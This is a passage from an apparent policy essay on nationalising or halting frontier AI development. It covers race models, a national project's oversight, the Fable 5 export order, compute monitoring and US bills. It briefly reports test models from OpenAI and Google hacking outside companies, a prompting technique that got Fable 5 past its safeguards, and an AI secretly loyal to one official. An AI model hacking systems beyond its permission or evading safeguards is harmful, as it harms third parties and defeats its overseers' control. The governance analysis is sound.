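| Three companies under a common rule | 36 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| Merger, China does not react | 24 months | 48 months | 24 months |
| Merger, China merges too | 24 months | 32 months | 8 months |

If China reacts, AGI arrives within 32 months even if the American project uses its whole lead to delay, compared with 36 months in the unregulated private race. The merger leaves less time, but it allows a pause near the end. Hadshar and Davidson think a pause is most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when the dangerous systems are close enough to study. The merger could therefore be safer than the private race if the project did pause. A common rule for the three companies would be better than either, provided China did not speed up in response.

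The government might find it politically hard to stop a project it created to beat China. If merging the companies into one project also made the contest more decisive, this could cancel the benefit of having fewer racers, as in Gan's model.

China's reaction is the hardest part to predict. The Cairo Review doubts that Beijing would rush to seize its own AI companies, because it can already steer them through licences, state contracts and access to computing power, and a takeover could drive away their best researchers. But Beijing might take harder measures if American laboratories crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms. Chinese analysts already see Anthropic engineers' work inside the US National Security Agency as a sign that Washington is turning AI into a military asset.

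China might also be unable to keep up, because merging its companies would not give it more advanced chips. It might then rely more on theft or sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "extreme escalation" as the typical outcome of an American "Manhattan Project".

### Who would watch the project?

A single project would also have fewer outsiders able to detect misconduct. Its leaders might, for example, train an AI to secretly obey one official. Competing companies would have the expertise to notice this and a reason to expose it. They also sell their best models to stay in business, whereas a project without competitors could keep its best systems for itself and the government. Hadshar and Davidson worry that such a project would make a coup easier.

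Secrecy would make oversight harder still. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed. Harry Truman did not know about it as vice president and found out only after President Roosevelt died.

A national project might add little concentration if companies were going to merge anyway. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private firms, and accepts that this could reduce the number of leading projects from about four to one. It adds that rising training costs may leave only a few in any case. But Hadshar and Davidson do not think costs make a single project inevitable. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the market and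 both make a profit.

Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they are very unsure. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who thought such a catastrophe much more likely might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a long pause.

Some people who strongly fear losing control of AI also reject a national project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's technical governance team compares an American national project with private development under light regulation. The team rates the risk of loss of control as high in both. It rates the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high under private development, because a national project would give fewer people access to dangerous models. But it rates the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high under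 a national project and medium under private development. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The team also sees a safety advantage in a national project, because a government could more easily halt one project than several.

### Three reasons for public control

Supporters of public control want it for very different purposes. The US-China Commission wants to win the race. The first of the 32 recommendations in its 2024 report was a Manhattan Project-style programme, according to MeriTalk. The Commission also wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies. Such a programme could add public money to the private race without merging the companies.

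In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want a government to leave the race. They propose taking over OpenAI and Anthropic only if the companies fail financially. Researchers would then work in something like national laboratories, and public utilities would run the data centres. The laboratories would try to make AI useful instead of pursuing AGI, and would train fewer large models because they would not have to impress investors.

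The government takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic that Schneier and Sanders propose would slow the race if the government kept to their aims and other companies did not take the lead. They would cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels and let dissatisfied researchers leave. Some would probably join Google, Meta or a new company, so the domestic race could continue. The condition for the takeover also looked far from being met in late 2026, because investors valued both companies highly.

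The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalize the AI companies without waiting for them to fail. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich owners should not control. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he says the owners should receive nothing and treats nationalization as a matter of popular sovereignty. But he objects that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State". He suggests seizing the companies under a national defence law, which could give that part of the government even more control unless Congress created a different owner.

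Politicians have also discussed buying part of the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. President Trump's version of the idea would make the public a partner "in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A government with equal stakes in every company would gain nothing when one took business from another, so it would have less reason to let them race. But it would need voting control to slow them down, and its share of the profits would give it a reason not to do so.

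### Reasons to keep the companies private

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in American AI companies. The US government would still regulate the companies and could stop unsafe work, but would promise not to seize them. A rival country might own up to 20% of a company.

Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than nationalisation by the United States, which would give control to 4.2% of the world's people and exclude everyone else. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. An American national project would have a coefficient of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. Worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so it is somewhat less unequal but still leaves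 most of the control with rich people.

Foreign shareholders would also lose less if an American company won. If two teams each own 20% of the other's prize, the winner gets 80 out of 100 and the loser gets 20. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this lowers enmity from 1 to 0.75 and reduces a 50% risk of disaster to 33%.

Foreign shares in the companies would help much less if China feared military defeat more than lost profits. Bostrom accepts that rival countries would probably continue their own projects, especially if the United States might refuse to sell them its best AI. A promise not to seize the companies or cancel the shares would also be hardest to trust in a crisis, when the government would be most tempted to break it.

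Bostrom does not decide whether there should be one company or several. In one version of the plan, a favoured company buys its competitors and the government waives antitrust law. This would end the domestic race without nationalisation, but it would remove the competitors that could monitor the company.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer objects to both full and partial government ownership. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, while public ownership would leave officials to choose the winners. He prefers taxes and general regulations. His argument is mainly about progress, and someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may welcome a slower project, as long as foreign rivals do not overtake it.

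The economist Tyler Cowen expects nationalisation to give the lead to America's competitors. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises his reasons: private companies built the strongest models even in China, governments have a poor record with advanced software, and top researchers can earn tens of millions of dollars. Cowen, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, also worries about a national project that succeeds. In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he writes that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself".

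He worries that a slow national project may lose the race and that a fast one may make its government too powerful. Either problem would count against a takeover, but the two would require different remedies.

### Would a government in a hurry keep its safeguards?

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how a government could make its own project safer, without saying whether it should start one. The plan has seven parts:

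- Staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model becomes much larger, and whenever it shows a dangerous ability. They can also raise concerns anonymously.
- Staff and leaders can stop training in an emergency.
- A civilian board of technical experts has legal power to block important decisions.
- Auditors and a separate risk team check the project's work.
- A group follows rival projects and prepares for diplomatic crises.
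- Another group develops ways to verify international agreements.
- The board limits how far AI systems may take over the project's research.

Even a junior researcher could halt a training run. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Developers would also need the board's approval before training a model, refining it, using it internally or giving it more access to other systems. At each point they would present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. The board could approve the step only by a supermajority.

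Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a complete safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025. A board that followed the rules strictly would therefore probably have to stop the project for long periods. In the merger example, a two-month delay at each of a single model's four checkpoints would use up the whole 8-month lead.

Unlike a company, a national project could pause without a domestic competitor overtaking it. But Hastings-Woodhouse warns that fear of foreign rivals could lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests are inconclusive. Marshal Nedelin made a similar choice when he kept engineers working on a fuelled missile.

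Safeguards can also disappear when a government changes. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. A board created by law would be harder to remove, although Congress could still weaken it or cut its funding. Officials may also treat a developer's limits on use as obstacles. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use emergency powers to change the company's terms of service, as jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*

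A national project would be most likely to keep the safeguards that delay it least. Reports and anonymous complaints take little time, and a government that wants to win still needs to know when its systems fail. It would be much more tempted to overrule a board that stopped work for six months while China continued.

#### Sharing control between countries

Safeguards might be harder to remove from a project that several countries control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes one modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them.

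The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founders, and any four founders could block a major decision.

The plan also includes physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder could shut down the project's data centres. The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders. An American president who wanted to ignore a pause would have to deal with foreign governments as well as a domestic board.

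The United States could still leave and take control of the half of the computing power on its territory. Forethought doubts that the United States would let other countries hold shutdown switches, and suggests that each country might instead be able to destroy only its own share of the chips. The plan's author tentatively favours an international project but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal.

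China could join, but not as a founder. Even if it bought all 23% of the shares available to countries that join later, it could not block a major decision alone, because that takes more than a third of the votes. It might therefore prefer to continue its own project, and the coalition would still be in a race.

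## Do governments have the power to halt private AI development?

A government that doesn't own AI companies could still order them to stop racing, as Tomasik hoped governments would do through moratoria. It would need legal authority, a way to tell whether companies are obeying, and a way to punish those that aren't. In June 2026 the US government took a leading AI model off the market within hours. Stopping a company from building the next one would be harder, because the laws the government used cover who may receive a technology, not who may develop it.

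### Three earlier halts

The strongest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made a new government agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the only legal owner of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of almost every plant that could produce it. Companies such as General Electric ran some of these plants, but only as contractors. The act also made most information about producing and using fissile material secret by default. Officials later argued that this covered even ideas that a private citizen had worked out alone. Congress let companies own reactors under licence in 1954, and let them own the fuel in 1964.

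Congress can therefore close a whole field to private companies. But the 1946 law was unusually easy to enforce. The government had created the nuclear industry and owned nearly all of it, and nobody could produce fissile material without a very large plant. A similar law for AI would take a working business away from companies that had built it with private money.

The rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, were much weaker. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, including some that could have made bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Safety guidelines replaced the pause after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February. The National Institutes of Health issued the guidelines in 1976 but could enforce them only by withdrawing grants. Bills to extend them to private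 laboratories failed in Congress, and companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

The guidelines affected competitors unevenly. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to work at Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because the guidelines required extreme containment for copying human genes. Genentech, a young private company, avoided the strictest rules by building the insulin gene from chemicals, and it made human insulin in bacteria first. Because the company had no federal grants, it had no legal duty to follow the guidelines.

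Congress would not extend the federal guidelines on recombinant DNA research to private laboratories, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is based, did so within the city. Its council called a moratorium on the riskier experiments in 1976, and in February 1977 it made the guidelines binding on every laboratory, public or private.

The federal government used its funding as leverage again in October 2014, when it stopped paying for new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers with other sources of money to stop too, but did not require them to. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials adopted a review process that also covered only federally funded work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause and told officials to draft a plan for dealing with research done without federal money, including new legislation if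 needed.

Such rules would have even less effect in AI. University biologists depend on federal grants, but the leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers. The government could stop buying a company's models, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but the company could keep building them.

### How the government switched off Fable 5

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for use in defence. Fable 5 was the same model with strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Companies could choose whether to take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI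 models offline* (2026).

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's AI models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was removing both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. Its older models stayed available. The order was the first export control to target specific AI models, as Chow (2026) notes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*.

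Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could also write the same exploit code (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

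On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, but its letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless programming requests. The company made four promises:

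- The government gets earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- Anthropic quickly tells officials about serious ways around those safeguards.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and its competitors on a common voluntary standard.

Anthropic had other reasons to settle. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could have interfered with the company's planned share sale. A government that can threaten a company's income may be able to get promises from it that the law doesn't require.

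But the order did not limit development. Anthropic could still train new models and use Mythos 5 in its own research, with no limit on computing power. The main obstacle to research was the ban on foreign employees using the models, which could have slowed the work had it lasted. Rozenshtein warns that such a ban might also exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. A halt to sales can free chips for research, although it also cuts the income that pays for them.

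### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once. According to Just Security, the department had fairly often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. But the order covered people from every foreign country, and the department did not explain in the letter how the models would help military intelligence.

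It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. That rule fits the sharing of a model's weights, but a customer who types a question never receives the weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

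Officials could reply that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train a copy. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply is unconvincing. Skilled engineers can also reconstruct some of a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, well before a court would usually decide such a case. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, but noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use. Many lawmakers evidently doubted that existing law went that far.

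The lack of process also drew criticism. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the letter had not needed approval from other departments. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary framework. Some members of Congress objected to officials making policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that officials could use the same controls to discipline companies that defied them. That worry is reasonable given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, even if the security concern in June was genuine.

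Other objections concerned cost and effectiveness. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that period lasts six months, Fable 5's time offline used up about a tenth of it. An essay from the R Street Institute argued that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, and software has few of them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, downloadable models were 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities in October. Keeping one model off the market may therefore delay the spread of its abilities by only about half a year, unless the government can also stop the models that follow, some of which are Chinese.

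### Requests to pause

Officials can also request restrictions without ordering them. That summer the government asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Like the order to Anthropic, this request concerned who could use a finished model.

A later request reportedly concerned research itself. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a New York Times report from early December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had in recent weeks asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. A small team that coordinated with the agency would do any further work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Google had also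 made unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, though to a lesser extent. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) saying that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. They announced no pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. By 8 December the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

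If the original reports are right, this was the closest the government had publicly come to halting a line of AI research. The reports mention no law that would have forced the companies to comply. Even if the companies had fully complied, the effect would have been limited, because models that get better at mathematics in general will probably also get better at breaking codes.

The NSA's authority over researchers has proved limited before. In 1978 the US government, on the agency's advice, ordered the computer scientist George Davida to keep a cipher device secret after he applied to patent it. The government withdrew the order within months, after public protests. The NSA then worked with academics on a voluntary system for reviewing their papers before publication.

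AI companies may find it harder than academics to refuse the government, because they want government contracts and permission to sell their models abroad. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or held back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and considers it smart, proactive work. Secret review can be quick and protect sensitive findings, but outsiders cannot check what standard officials apply or whether they treat companies equally.

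### Stronger powers at home

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials and facilities and require companies to put defence orders first. Its main purpose is to increase production, but directing resources to one use takes them away from another. In October 1942, the War Production Board used similar powers to close most American gold mines so that miners and equipment would move to mining metals the war effort needed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government did not owe the mine owners compensation.

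A president could try to use the Defense Production Act to direct chips away from training new models. Courts might be less willing to accept this in peacetime. Even during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to prevent a strike, because Congress had not given him that power. President Biden's 2023 order used the Act more modestly. It required developers to report information about training runs above 10^26 operations, but did not stop any training.

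A licensing law would be clearer. Nobody in the United States may run a nuclear power station or sell a new medicine without approval, but no federal law requires permission to train an AI model. Bills on AI were pending in Congress in late 2026. Companies might challenge a licensing requirement as a restriction on free speech. In 1999 a panel of federal judges ruled in favour of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. A limit on running tens of thousands of chips would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing an algorithm.

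The government could also restrict chips or electricity, but this would slow development without stopping it, because developers could keep using the chips they already have. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total in use is growing at the same rate, a one-year ban on new chips would leave the world with 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Refusing to connect new data centres to the grid would have a similar effect. To stop development altogether, officials would have to control how companies use their existing chips.

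### What China can order

The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles. In July 2021 it banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit and from raising money for such tutoring on the stock market. The companies had no realistic way to fight this in court. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people that year. Within months the government had ended most of a large and previously lawful industry, though some tutoring continued in secret.

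China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer it to the Chinese public. These companies must control what their systems produce. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a more powerful system for its own use without approval under these rules, much as Anthropic could keep working while Fable 5 was offline.

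The tutoring ban suggests that Beijing could close this gap quickly if it chose to. Enforcement would be harder in one respect, because a few researchers in a data centre are harder to notice than thousands of classrooms. But the government could focus on the small number of companies with enough chips for the largest training runs.

### How would anyone know that development had stopped?

Anyone who tried to use Fable 5 could see whether Anthropic had obeyed the June order. A halt to development is much harder to observe, and governments would first have to define it. The simplest definition is a limit on the operations used to train a model, such as the 10^26 in Biden's reporting rule. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced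 the frontier, used fewer operations than that, so this limit would have missed them.

*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that the largest models, including Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations. A limit at that level might therefore cover a few of the strongest systems.

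A lower limit would catch more, but it might have to fall faster than the earlier calculations suggested. In those calculations, algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, but Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate about six times in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The table compares the two rates for a model that needs 10^26 operations today, again with H100 chips and a 100-day training run.

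| Time from now | Chips needed if efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year | Chips needed if it grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 year | 10,000 | 4,800 |
| 2 years | 3,600 | 800 |
| 3 years | 1,300 | 130 |

At the faster rate, inspectors would soon have to look for projects that fit in an ordinary building. They would also have to look beyond the leading laboratories, which together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. A halt would slow the improvement of algorithms if those laboratories do most of the research, but others could continue the work.

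A company could also get around a limit of 10^26 operations by stopping just below it and calling the next stage of training a new model. To prevent this, a rule would have to count all the computing power used to develop a system, including the power used to train any older models that helped train it.

#### Progress without a larger training run

Even a perfect limit on training would not freeze what AI can do, because companies could get more out of their existing models by giving them more computing power to work on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

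OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until it could better understand and monitor its AI.

Kaplan welcomes the idea but describes drawbacks. The measure does not cover reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could therefore obey a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

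Governments could test those capabilities directly, but the tests are falling behind. Ho and colleagues point out that models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A halt based on tests would also come late, because a company has to build a model before anyone can test it.

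#### Watching the chips at work

Another approach is to measure what companies do with their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company record the kind of work and the chip-hours used for every job its chips perform, then publish the totals. In its example, capability research takes 66% of computing power without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it takes 20%, and 51% goes to customers.

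A company could cheat by recording research as work for customers, or by describing capability research as safety research. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing power, auditors could confirm a cut from 66% to 20% but not a near-total halt. They could not tell whether laboratories were spending 5% on capability research or the common rule's 0.06%, and in Gan's model of three laboratories, the risk is far higher if each spends 5%.

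Auditors also need to see the evidence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also gave METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. To enforce a compulsory halt, government inspectors would need a legal right to see such evidence and enough security to keep it from the company's rivals.

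## Would governments halt private development, and would it make the race safer?

The power to halt private development matters only if a government is willing to use it. Chalmers reports in *The Singularity* (2010) that cadets and staff at West Point thought the US government would be unwilling, because it would see advanced AI built in China as far riskier than advanced AI built in America.

In his statements in autumn 2026, President Trump became more open to some rules on AI. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). A halt that China did not join would not meet that condition.

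His officials have been more willing to intervene in particular cases. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in what the administration said and did after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Audits and delayed releases let research continue, so the West Point objection applies less strongly to them than to a halt.

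### Voters and a lawsuit

The public is more worried about speed. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Hashim and colleagues cite a later poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. Neither result shows how many people would still want a slowdown if it meant China taking the lead.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and strong legislation had become much more likely. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

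On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sought a halt that would need neither Congress nor the president. They asked a San Francisco court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings. Those laws allow a court to order a business to stop an unfair practice, but private plaintiffs must show that the practice has already lost them money or property. That requirement is hard to meet when the feared harm is a catastrophe that has not happened. Even a complete victory would bind only five American companies. Another lawsuit accuses some of them of illegally agreeing to slow down.

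### What three bills could stop

Congress had passed none of the main AI safety bills by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, noted in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The three proposals that now matter most are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and House Republican Celeste Maloy. The table uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act, as Trahan's office describes it in a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and Hashim and colleagues' account of the other two.

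| Proposal | What it could stop | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | Provisional orders last 45 days and final ones 90 days, with renewal possible; officials have 180 days to write the main rules |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, using independent testers | Approval comes before each release |
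| SAFE AI Act | Release of a dangerous model, or growth in capabilities beyond a set rate | The Commerce Secretary and the department's AI testing centre, CAISI, with government evaluators inside companies | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. It still gives the government power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

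Requiring approval for release would not have prevented OpenAI's incident in the summer, because the models that hacked outside systems were unreleased. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers internal use, and the SAFE draft requires tests before a company uses a new model internally. But an emergency order would come in time only if someone recognised the danger first.

The July FRONTIER Act also leaves out most of Anthropic's 2026 models, because it applies only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill lets officials raise that threshold by rule, but they would need to lower it as algorithms improve. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the office responsible for these rules in a single line of its definitions.

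An emergency order also stops only one developer. A company that loses 90 days while four close rivals continue may fall behind all of them. The SAFE draft comes closest to a rule for all developers, because it would let CAISI limit how fast every frontier developer's capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs they use. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to prevent fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait for most of these measures the draft's biggest problem.

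A fourth bill, from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited OpenAI's hack of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Another incident could lead more politicians to support such powers. Google has since disclosed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during tests in May, as LawAI notes in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Even so, none of these bills would impose a general moratorium on private development, and the most likely halt in the United States is a temporary order against one model.

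### Who would still be racing?

A moratorium could take at least four forms, which differ mainly in who continues.

| Halt | Who still races | Speed | Where people and chips could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one leading country | Foreign companies and governments | Full speed, unless they relied on copying the leader | Abroad, or into services based on existing models |
| On companies but not their government | The government's project and its foreign rivals | Depends on how many chips the project gets | Into the government's project |
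| In the United States and China | Developers elsewhere and hidden projects | Slower, because they have fewer chips | To other countries, unless export rules prevent it |
| Everywhere | Hidden projects | Slowest | Into services and safety research |

#### One country stops

If the United States is a year ahead of China and stops alone, the world's most advanced AI stops improving until China catches up. That takes a year, or longer if Chinese developers had been copying American models. After that, China sets the pace. A six-month halt would use up only half the lead, so a short halt is less risky for a leading country than the West Point argument implies.

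Gan's results can be extended to a longer halt. Suppose five equal labs are racing, three American and two Chinese, with an 81% risk of catastrophe. If the American labs stop for good, the two Chinese labs slow down because they have fewer rivals, and the risk falls to 53%. But if there is no catastrophe, a Chinese lab is certain to win.

Whether the US government should accept this depends on its enmity, e. As in the earlier model, an American victory is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a Chinese victory 1 − e. Racing avoids disaster 19% of the time, and Chinese labs win two-fifths of those races, so racing is worth 0.19 × (1 − 0.4e). Halting is worth 0.47 × (1 − e), which is higher if e is below about 0.71. A government that finds a Chinese victory half as bad as a disaster should stop even if China does not, while one that finds it 90% as bad should race. If American labs would win 90% of the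 races that avoid disaster, the threshold for e falls to 0.62.

These results depend on Gan's pessimistic assumptions about the danger. If the risk were the same 25% whether two labs or five raced, stopping alone would give up the prize without making anyone safer. The cadets' argument is therefore strongest for a government that thinks AI is only moderately dangerous, or that fears China almost as much as a catastrophe.

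#### Companies stop but their government continues

Tomasik wrote about moratoria on private development, but these could leave governments racing each other. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put US nuclear development under government control, and the US stockpile still grew from about ten nuclear weapons that year to more than a thousand in 1953.

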